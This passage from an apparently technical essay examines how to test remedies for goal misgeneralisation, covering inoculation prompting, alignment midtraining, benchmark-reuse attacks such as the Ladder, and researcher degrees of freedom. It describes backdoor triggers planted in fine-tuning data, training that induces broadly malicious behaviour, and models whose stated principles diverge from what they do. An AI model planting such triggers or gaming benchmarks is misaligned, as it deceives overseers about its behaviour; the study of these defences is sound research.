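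The kind of question also matters. The HappyFaces announcement contrasts asking a person to label one strange image with asking which of two classifications they intended. The answer to the second question applies to the whole task and makes better use of the person's time. Similarly, an expert can settle a CoinRun agent's goal by saying "coins, not walls", whereas telling it to jump corrects only one action. But an agent can ask which candidate a person intended only if it already has both, and diversification methods are meant to find them.

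### Telling a language model what not to learn

The games have counterparts in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on examples of a task. The examples often combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and the model may show both in other situations.

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Two teams studied it at the same time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) used open models, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

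Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school maths problems so that they were always in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them picked up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the designer's instruction determined which habit the model kept. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to turn it into a general habit.

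The designer's instruction has to name the right shortcut. Wichers and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others 0 to 2. In the test data, the pattern was reversed. With the best instruction about the ambiance pattern, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the misleading data. Instructions that made the same claim about food or shoe size, as a designer who guessed the wrong shortcut might write, did much worse.

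Wichers and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, because users must know the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The wording of the instruction also matters. In a test of whether a model agrees with wrong answers to maths problems, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction far less effective. A designer who can try several wordings and look at the test scores therefore has an advantage over one who must choose in advance. On the restaurant reviews, however, even the worst wording about ambiance beat the main rival method.

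A vaguer description may also work. Some narrow training sets, such as programs with security holes, make a model behave badly in general, for example by promoting hostile views of humanity. Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter this effect in three datasets: insecure programs, answers that game a measure of success, and odd tastes in art and music. It greatly reduced the general bad behaviour in all three. The same sentence worked for each dataset without mentioning programs or music, so it is close to a single assumption that covers many ambiguities. But the researchers already knew that all three datasets caused this kind of harm.

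The researchers used a less specific instruction in a test with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The training set contained 6,000 insecure programs with a special string of characters in the request and 6,000 secure programs without it. An instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only when the request contains "an unusual token" largely stopped the trigger from working. Writing it didn't require knowing the string or which examples contained it. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the defender had to know what kind of problem to expect, but not the particular case. A company that suspects tampering with its data could be in that position.

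Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model while removing the part of its internal activity that represents an unwanted concept, so that the model can't learn to rely on it. Someone first has to find that part and judge that it is unwanted. They might be able to find it by inspecting the model, without having named the concept beforehand, but the available comparison did not test this.

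That comparison comes from *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Their method trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the unwanted trait, attaches them during fine-tuning and then discards them. Each of the nine set-ups had one trait designated as wanted and one as unwanted. On average, the new method gave the best balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, and concept ablation did less well, though the uncertainty was large.

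In three of the set-ups, a prompt could not reliably produce the unwanted trait. In one, the trait was writing in a cipher the model had not yet learned, so an accurate description was not enough. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these three set-ups, and concept ablation was slightly better. The adapters, which had learned from examples, did well in all three.

Riché and colleagues also tested a method that uses no description of the unwanted trait and instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on neutral text. It did worst of the four existing methods overall, even though the researchers picked the best of three settings for each set-up. This is unsurprising, because both traits tend to spread to new situations and the penalty does not distinguish the one to keep. Later work in this line still requires the unwanted trait to be specified. *Don't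 Inoculate Everything* (2026), which varies the instructions given with clean examples, has a designated unwanted trait and a fixed prompt for each of its six set-ups.

### Telling it what to want

Alignment midtraining describes the intended goal instead. Before fine-tuning a model on examples, developers train it on many documents about how it should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried this with deliberately ambiguous data in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

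Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The two possible motives were to follow a charter, whose rules cover skills and fair turns but not cost, or to maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Both motives led to the same choice in the 8,192 fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second group chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time.

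A description of the intended goal can resolve the ambiguity in the examples, and the charter documents did not have to warn against greed to do this. The researchers knew the rival motive but took some care to keep it out of the documents. The AI model that planned titles and topics received neither rule, although the models that wrote the text received the rule they were writing about.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first group, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. Fewer than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. As in CoinRun, a few separating examples had a large influence, which helps if they are correct but is dangerous if they are mistakes. The charter-trained models talked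 about the charter in much the same way and endorsed it about equally often whether or not they had been trained on the conflicting examples, so an interview would not have revealed which of them still followed it.

The effect also depended on the training method. In experiments with another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on worked examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

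Baines and colleagues also tested behaviour that the fine-tuning examples never showed. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit was smaller when the documents only described the two clauses, without worked cases. In a second setting, with an invented version of the Python programming language, models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning went on. These tests are the closest this line of work has come to an unforeseen situation, although the documents described every rule. The results are weak because most conditions had only one training run, and AI companies may have better training recipes than the public ones.

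Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported in 2026 that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. According to Baines and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better results the same year. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow improved its behaviour in agent tests it had not trained on, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning.

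## Does research on test-set reuse settle the matter?

A designer who at first knows nothing about a benchmark's hidden ambiguity can still learn about the test by repeatedly submitting versions of a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the method may suit those particular test items better than it suits the task, which is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers in adaptive data analysis have worked out how bad this problem can get and found that it is usually mild in practice. If their findings applied to goal misgeneralisation benchmarks, there would be less reason to worry about what designers know.

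### How earlier scores can spoil later ones

Suppose a test set has $n$ items drawn at random, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score will differ a little from the model's true accuracy, which is its accuracy on the whole population of possible items. If somebody fixes $k$ models before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\ \le\ 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

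The largest error therefore grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. For 10,000 items, this is about 2 percentage points with 100 models and would be only 3 points with 10,000 models.

The inequality no longer applies in this form if the designer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain why with a tree. The first score can take $n+1$ values, and the designer might respond to each with a different second model, whose score can again take $n+1$ values, and so on. The calculation has to allow for every model that could have come up, which may be as many as $(n+1)^k$. The logarithm of that number, $k\log(n+1)$, replaces $\log k$ in the inequality. Ignoring the factor of $\log(n+1)$, the worst error is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10,000 items and 100 models, that is 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

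*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how such errors can arise on a test with two possible answers per item.

1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list scored slightly above 50% on these items by chance, and the majority vote combines these small gains into a larger one. The final list was made without any knowledge of the task, so its true accuracy is still 50%. For a test with 10,000 items, the reported scores should be roughly as follows.

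| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

With 100 lists, the attack gains only about 2 points rather than the 10 given by $\sqrt{k/n}$, because that formula leaves out a constant factor. But its gain keeps growing with the number of submissions, while the gain from picking the luckiest single list hardly changes.

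### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that resists this attack. It keeps the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, and otherwise it repeats the old one. Designers therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations. Few random lists clear the margin, and each one that does raises the score the next must beat, so the attacker has little to combine.

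With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 10,000 items, this is 0.11 after 100 submissions and 0.12 after 10,000. The guarantee is no better than $\sqrt{k/n}$ after 100 submissions, when $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.10, but after 10,000 $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 1 and guarantees nothing. Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own.

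*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an attacker can get round the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, and that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about a million test items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only one account. The attacker tracks which change caused each jump in the published score and builds the final model from those changes.

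The Ladder also helps explain why ordinary research may be safer than the worst case. Blum and Hardt note that people are in effect already following the Ladder's rule if they use a test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best.

### Why practice looks better

Researchers have used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled pictures, for many years, so these are good places to look for adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

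They split the change in a model's error into three parts. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the old and new test sets, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the populations they come from. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{different populations}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

Sampling error could account for about one point of the drop at most. The models with the best original scores tended to lose the least. If adaptive overfitting accounted for the rest of the drop, recent models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks became dominant, lost 11.0 points, while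 the model with the top original score lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest new pictures, so they concluded that the new tests were slightly harder.

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows competitors their scores on one part, and decides the winner on the other. The split is usually random, so both parts come from the same population. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, and found little or no adaptive overfitting. Any overfitting among the top entries typically raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or parts that were not comparable. In the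 competitions scored by accuracy, 10,000 test items seemed a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

One possible reason for these results is that researchers followed the Ladder's rule without meaning to. Hardt and Recht give another, which is that models resemble each other. If a stronger model gets right nearly everything a weaker one does, the two aren't independent attempts, and the number of truly different models is much smaller than $k$. They don't think these reasons explain everything, but both make the worst case less likely.

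### Tuning on the test set and richer feedback

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers break the rule against choosing settings with test data. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets, using eight network architectures for each dataset. In each run, they trained 30 models with random settings, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data.

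Choosing settings by test score raised the reported accuracy in all 40 combinations of dataset and architecture. The average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language dataset. In 35 combinations, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When only one architecture's settings were chosen this way, it overtook another architecture in 18 of the 40 cases, but when all of them were, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings changed places. The researchers tried settings at random, and they warn that a search in which each choice builds on earlier scores could overfit more.

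These gains are tiny compared with the 18.4 points that oracle selection added to IRM's score on Colored MNIST. The difference probably comes from the data. Fregonara and colleagues drew validation and test items from the same population, so the test scores could be misleading only by chance. In Colored MNIST, the test scores also show that colour is no longer a reliable cue, which nobody could learn from held-out training data. Goal misgeneralisation benchmarks are like Colored MNIST in this respect, so the study's reassuring result doesn't apply to them.

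Richer feedback can also make reuse more dangerous. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria. Users may weight the criteria differently, so many submissions can be the best so far under some weighting, and each one gives the designer new information. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only like $\log k$. But if the number of criteria grows like $\log k$, the test set has to grow like $\sqrt{k}$, which is as bad as having no Ladder.

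They then attacked four benchmarks for language models. Their programs sent each question to one of two models at random, and they combined the luckiest programs by majority vote. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

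Some of the better goal misgeneralisation benchmarks give this richer feedback, such as separate scores for the intended and proxy goals, or results at several mix rates. The Kaggle results are a weaker guide to these benchmarks because Kaggle's competitors saw a single score.

AI agents can also reuse a benchmark far faster than people. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that change themselves and keep the changes that seem to help. One existing selection method accepted 71 false improvements even with 10,000 test items. The paper's own method, REUSE, kept the difference between measured and true performance within one standard error of zero, so fast reuse does not necessarily cause overfitting.

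### Methods that fit into a few words

Another approach bounds the error using the amount of information in the final method rather than the number of submissions. At most $2^b$ methods can be described in $b$ bits, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for all of them at once to the order of $\sqrt{b/n}$, however many versions the designer tried. But modern networks have millions of parameters, so a naive count of bits gives a bound too loose to be useful.

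Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, get round this by describing the method to an expert who has been asleep since the test set was created. She knows everything the field knew up to then but nothing it has learned since. The $b$ in the formula is the length of the shortest description that lets her reproduce the result. She cannot have learned anything about the test set, so any information about it that she needs has to be in the description.

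For ImageNet, whose test dates from 2012, the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is cheap because the expert knows the technique. The designer can't simply write "use batch normalisation", because researchers invented that later and it may have become popular precisely because it does well on such tests. Spelling it out costs about 100 bits. Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits to describe ResNet-152, a well-known network with a test error of 4.49%, and concluded that its true error was at most 7.39%. (Here an error means that the right label was not among the network's five best guesses.)

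The result depends on when the expert fell asleep. The description takes 426 bits if she knows AlexNet, an influential network whose designers may have developed it without the 2012 test data. If she doesn't, the description takes 729 bits and the limit on the error rises to 8.49%.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, carried out this thought experiment with agents running on the language model Claude Opus. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start with no memory of earlier work. Their procedure, the fresh-reproducer test, has three steps.

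1. An explorer agent develops a model over many rounds, guided by its scores on validation data.
2. A second agent reads the record of this work and summarises the strategy in a very short prompt.
3. A fresh reproducer agent gets the prompt, some starter code and the training data. It sees neither the validation data nor the explorer's code, and it has to build a model of its own.

The researchers ran the test on eight datasets, including images, text and tables. The explorers reached a new best score 41 times, and in 38 of those cases the reproducers came within 5% of it or beat it, using prompts of only 32 tokens. Without a strategy in the prompt, they only got as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the strategies helped even though they contained very little information. In a separate experiment, the explorers did just as well when told only whether a model had beaten the previous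 best, which suggests that they had not been relying on small differences between scores.

To check that the test can detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data itself and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the validation result at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

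The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers only the reproducer's model and treats every string of tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, it still allows an error of 20 points for a 32-token prompt. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. They also warn that an agent may have seen validation data during its original training, although they found no sign of this.

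### One ambiguity is one draw

All of these results concern whether a score would hold up on new items from the same population. In CoinRun, the new items would be more levels with randomly placed coins. A designer who reads about the moving coin, builds a method around it and submits the method once has not overfitted adaptively. The score will accurately estimate how the method does on CoinRun, but it may be weak evidence of how the method would do if something other than the coin moved.

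A formula with two levels makes the difference clear. Suppose a benchmark has $m$ ambiguities with $n$ test items each, and researchers want to know a method's average success over ambiguities of this general kind. If they draw the ambiguities at random, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{mn}.$$

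Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the method's true success rate varies from one ambiguity to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much results vary between items with the same ambiguity. Adding test items reduces the second term, but the first can only be reduced by adding more ambiguities.

ACE's CoinRun test had 50,000 levels and one ambiguity. ACE got the coin in 71.70% of the levels, so the second term is $0.717\times0.283/50{,}000$, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points. The first term is $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ itself, and nobody can estimate it from a single ambiguity. If success rates typically differed by 20 points from one ambiguity to another, the standard error of the average would be 20 points, a hundred times larger than the figure based on levels alone. Ten million levels would not reduce it. (Variation between training runs would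 add a further term.)

Roelofs and colleagues found a milder case on Kaggle. One of their exceptions had a test set of about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. They treated the test set as effectively small because recordings from the same person are alike. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun test is like 50,000 recordings from one person.

The ImageNet replication also shows why the first term matters. The researchers copied the original procedure very carefully, but accuracy fell by more than ten times the sampling error. If a small, unintended change in the population can cause a drop this large, replacing the coin with a different ambiguity could have a much larger effect.

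The best remedy for CoinRun may not be the best elsewhere, even though the ranking of models held up on the new ImageNet test. The ImageNet models all had to do the same task as before, on slightly harder pictures. When researchers changed the shortcut or the mix rate, the order of remedies often changed. D-BAT and DivDis swap places as the mix rate moves from 1 to 0.5, and the remedies that did best on VQA-CP fell behind an ordinary model on the nine tests of Si and colleagues.

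A more serious objection is that the formula assumes the ambiguities are a random sample. Nobody has a list of all ambiguities to draw from, and researchers choose which ones to publish. The objection is right, but it makes matters worse for a benchmark with one ambiguity, because a biased choice adds a further error that the formula leaves out.

None of this matters if the claim is only about CoinRun. The 50,000 levels and the standard error of 0.2 points support the claim that an agent gets the coin in 71.70% of such levels. But the wider claim, that the method can deal with goal misgeneralisation, rests on a single case, CoinRun.

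### A three-word hint

A short description is good protection against adaptive overfitting because it takes a lot of information to fit the quirks of thousands of test items. The counting argument shows how much. For luck alone to raise a score by $\varepsilon$ on $n$ items, the description has to contain roughly

$$b\ \ge\ \frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\ln 2}$$

bits. ACE's lead over the standard agent was 12.57 points on 50,000 levels, so fitting the quirks of those levels would have taken about 2,280 bits. That is more than five times the length of the description of ResNet-152. If Aligned AI had published a short and complete description of ACE that others could reproduce, this explanation for the lead could be ruled out.

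Knowledge of the ambiguity can be stated far more briefly. In CoinRun, the three words "seek the object" may be all a designer needs, because the coin is an object and the right end of the level is a place. The designer could follow this hint by adding a reward for touching objects, or by choosing a network that pays more attention to small objects than to position. The method would then work on new CoinRun levels, and someone new who reproduced it with the same hint would do just as well, so it would pass every test described so far.

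The hint would also help in the first maze, but not in the second maze or in keys and chests, where both candidate goals are objects. The same three words can therefore look like a general solution or look useless, depending on which benchmark the designer used. Keeping the description short is no safeguard, because even the shortest description can contain the one bit needed to decide between two goals.

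Short prompts work so well for Bertran's agents because the reproducer already knows a lot about machine learning and needs only a few reminders. The same knowledge makes a hint about the ambiguity more powerful, because an agent that reads "the coin moves" can work out most of what a designer would do with that fact.

### Adapting the two tests

Arora and Zhang built a test to detect overfitting to test items, as did Bertran and colleagues. Either test could be adapted to detect knowledge of a hidden ambiguity. The adaptations proposed below are original, and nobody appears to have tried them.

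When Rip van Winkle's Razor is applied to a goal misgeneralisation benchmark, the expert's knowledge should end just before anyone describes the ambiguity. She knows the training data and the intended goal, but not the rival goal or what will change in the test. The method's designers give her a complete description of it, including how they collected unlabelled data, how the agent explored and when they stopped training. She marks each instruction that would make sense only to someone who knew about the ambiguity. The designers then replace every marked instruction with what she would have chosen, run the method again and report how far the score falls.

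In the chest X-ray experiment, for instance, she would mark the instruction to sample equal numbers of X-rays with and without a chest drain, because the task is to find collapsed lungs and she has no reason to think of drains. She would not mark ACE's use of two successive images, because that makes sense wherever the coin is.

This version measures an instruction by its effect on the score, in points, rather than by its length in bits. The original can allow 426 bits because, spread over 50,000 images, they raise the limit on the error by less than 3 points. When there is an ambiguity, a single bit may determine success or failure, so counting bits would be misleading.

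The obvious weakness is that real reviewers have read about CoinRun and would have to imagine that they hadn't. They may find an instruction natural only because they know the answer. They could also make the opposite mistake and mark an idea just because it is new. An expert who fell asleep before 2021 wouldn't have heard of DivDis or D-BAT, but she shouldn't mark them for that, because learning several hypotheses that disagree is a sensible plan for many ambiguities. She should mark the choice of a penalty that suits one mix rate if the designers can't defend it without referring to the benchmark.

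The fresh-reproducer test needs a bigger change. In the original, the reproducer works on the same task as the explorer. In the adapted version, it should also apply the description to a task with a different ambiguity, one that the description's writers did not know about. The table shows the expected results for three kinds of description.

| What the description contains | New levels of CoinRun | A task with another ambiguity |
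|---|---|---|
| Facts about particular test levels | Fails | Fails |
| "Seek the object" | Works | Works only if the intended goal is an object and the rival is not |
| A sound general method, such as learning several possible rewards and asking which one is intended | Works | Works |

The original test distinguishes the first row from the other two. Only the last column distinguishes a hint from a general method, and one new task may not be enough to tell them apart, since the hint will sometimes be right by luck. A reproducer could also fail on the new task because the task is harder, so researchers would need to run a ceiling agent and a reproducer without any description on it, to see how much a description could improve the result.

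Fresh agents would also let researchers measure directly how much it helps to know what will change in the test. Researchers could give 40 agents the same task and description of a method, and tell half of them in one extra sentence what the change will be. The difference between the two groups' average scores would estimate the effect of that sentence. Researchers still lack such a comparison for human designers, but running one with agents would be fairly cheap.

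This experiment would not work with CoinRun, because current language models have almost certainly read about the moving coin. Bertran and colleagues worry about agents that remember validation data, but an agent would need to remember only one sentence to spoil this experiment. Renaming the game and changing the coin's appearance might not be enough, since the agent could recognise the design. Researchers would need an ambiguity that nobody had published before the model's training ended.

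Neither adapted test shows how many versions the designers tried before they wrote their description. This hardly matters for ordinary overfitting, because choosing the best of 40 versions adds about 5 bits, which could raise the score on 50,000 levels by about 0.6 points through luck. But if the 40 versions tend to favour different goals, the designers can learn which goal the test rewards by seeing which version collects the most coins, and the description they publish may not show that they knew.

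## Which choices can tilt an experiment, and what can preregistration fix?

Papers about remedies seldom report how many versions the designers tried, or which reasonable choices they could have made instead. Psychologists call such undisclosed choices researcher degrees of freedom, and have measured how much they can skew results. Their usual solution is preregistration, which means fixing and recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis before seeing the results.

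### Four small liberties

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers looking for an effect that doesn't exist. They generated 15,000 experiments from random numbers, usually with two groups of 20 people. By convention, a difference between groups is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. A researcher who plans and runs a single test will therefore get a false positive in about 5% of such experiments. The simulated researchers instead ran more than one test on each experiment and counted it as a success if any test was significant.

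| Liberty | False positives |
|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes and test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account, or don't | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or don't | 12.6% |
| The first two liberties together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

A researcher would need about 18 independent tests to reach 60.7%. But the four liberties don't feel like 18 tests, because an honest researcher might take each one for good reasons.

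Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to "show" that a song can make people younger. According to their birth dates, students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than students who had heard another tune (p = 0.040). The short report was true, but it left out that there had been a third song, that the students had answered about a dozen questions, and that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

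### One analysis can be enough

Running only one analysis does not guarantee a 5% false-positive rate if the data influenced the choice of analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Let $y$ be the data, $\varphi$ the choices made in the analysis and $T$ the resulting test. A researcher who fixes $\varphi$ beforehand calculates $T(y;\varphi)$, while one without a plan usually calculates $T(y;\varphi(y))$, where other data would have led to other choices. Both run a single test, but the 5% guarantee holds only for the first, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

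One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study reporting that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink when they were most fertile. A pattern for pink alone would have fitted the theory just as well. The study counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. A similar study published in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14 and compared them with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not fishing for a result. Each choice probably seemed to the researchers the only sensible one.

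Even good statistical practice can make the choice of analysis depend on the data. In an example from the psychologist Rubin, a researcher sees that a sample's self-esteem scores are skewed and transforms them to suit the planned test. The transformation is reasonable, but it makes a false positive more likely.

Choices made after seeing a result can tilt a test of a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a team runs its method on CoinRun once, and the second hypothesis is "stay away from monsters". The team will probably look for a bug, change how the agent explores and try again, whereas it would have written the paper if the second hypothesis had been the coin. A team that succeeds the first time can truthfully report that it ran the method only once, but the success rate of its procedure also depends on the second attempts it would have made after a failure.

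Gelman and Loken add that these problems matter much less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Testing one trained agent on 50,000 CoinRun levels doesn't meet the sample-size condition for a claim about a training method, because the levels are a sample of situations for that agent and the claim needs a sample of agents.

### The same choices with agents

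Researchers have extra choices in reinforcement learning experiments because they also build the agent and the world it acts in. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes many of these choices. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measures the effects of several on ProcGen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

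The random seed sets an agent's starting weights and affects much of what it experiences. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of the agents trained with a common algorithm failed badly at a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few.

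They also tried to reproduce a well-known result in which the algorithm SAC beat an older one, DDPG, at making a simulated robot run. The original paper had used five runs. With 30 runs, SAC scored lower and varied more than the paper reported. The average matched once they added 10,000 steps of random exploration, which appeared in examples in the original team's code but not in the paper. The spread came close to the published spread only when they kept the best five of their 30 seeds, though this doesn't prove that the original team selected its seeds. Tuning the baseline also mattered. A well-tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC, and probably better when neither had the extra exploration. Designers know their own algorithm best and spend the most time on it, so a baseline with borrowed settings starts at a disadvantage.

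A less obvious choice is how to select a trained agent's actions. The agent's network gives each action a probability, and researchers can either draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. On ordinary CoinRun levels, where a coin is worth 10, Keshari's agents scored 5.72 with the first rule and 3.57 with the second, so the same networks got the coin in about 57% or 36% of levels depending on the rule. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored 3.28. Keshari's agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the gap would probably be smaller for the well-trained agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments, because their networks usually give the top action a larger share of the probability. But the ACE paper doesn't say which rule it used. Keshari also checked the code of earlier ProcGen papers and found that nine of the eleven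 projects that test on new levels had inherited a rule without explicitly choosing one for that test.

Six of those eleven also reported a running average over recent episodes during training. This average combines results from several versions of the agent, so it doesn't measure how well any single version performs. Researchers who test saved versions (checkpoints) separately can instead choose to report the best one.

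The choice of test levels can matter even when all the levels come from the same generator. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist, the game from which Langosco and colleagues made keys and chests. The p-value for the difference in score ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three random draws of test levels, so whether a researcher could have reported a significant difference depended on the draw.

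Time limits can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In Mountain Car, a classic test in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, one algorithm looked much better and more consistent with a limit of 200 steps per attempt than with a limit of 10,000, because the shorter limit cut off its worst attempts.

The choice of environments can reverse a conclusion. According to Patterson and colleagues, some researchers who tested exploration methods only on Atari games known to be hard to explore missed that simpler methods did better across the whole set of games. ACE reports results from a single environment, so readers can't tell whether the team tried the others or whether its conclusion would hold there.

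### Several ways to score CoinRun

Researchers have scored CoinRun with the moving coin in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues report the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin within 1,000 time steps. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* also scores whether the agent gets the coin, giving 10 points if it does and nothing for any other outcome, including running out of time. Langosco and colleagues instead count how often the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. They count deaths and stuck agents separately, on the training distribution.

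These rules can disagree about the same agents. The figures below are invented, and each column describes 100 test levels.

| Outcome | Standard agent | Clumsier agent | More agile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 35 | 10 | 32 |
| Dies, gets stuck or runs out of time | 5 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose all three agents run right and pick up coins only by accident. The clumsier agent collects no larger a share of coins than the standard one, but by Langosco's main count it misgeneralises in 10% of levels instead of 35%, which looks like a large improvement. The separate count of deaths would reveal the problem only if the agent were also clumsy on the training distribution. The more agile agent gains eight points on Armstrong's score because it survives long enough to bump into more coins. A remedy that only improved jumping could therefore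 be mistaken for a partial solution.

Neither rule is wrong, and a team that reports all three outcomes on the test levels lets readers apply either one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues go further in their grid-world experiments, reporting the average reward over 512 steps on 256 levels that separate the goals, the proxy reward on those levels, and the true reward on levels that don't separate the goals. A clumsy agent would do badly on all three measures.

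A short time limit would also penalise the behaviour that a remedy is supposed to produce, because an agent that turns back for a coin needs more time than one that keeps running.

### The best of several equal settings

Suppose a designer tries $k$ settings that are in truth equally good, trains one agent with each and reports the highest score. If $\mu$ is the true average score and the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected result is

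$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported score}]=\mu+c_k\,\sigma,$$

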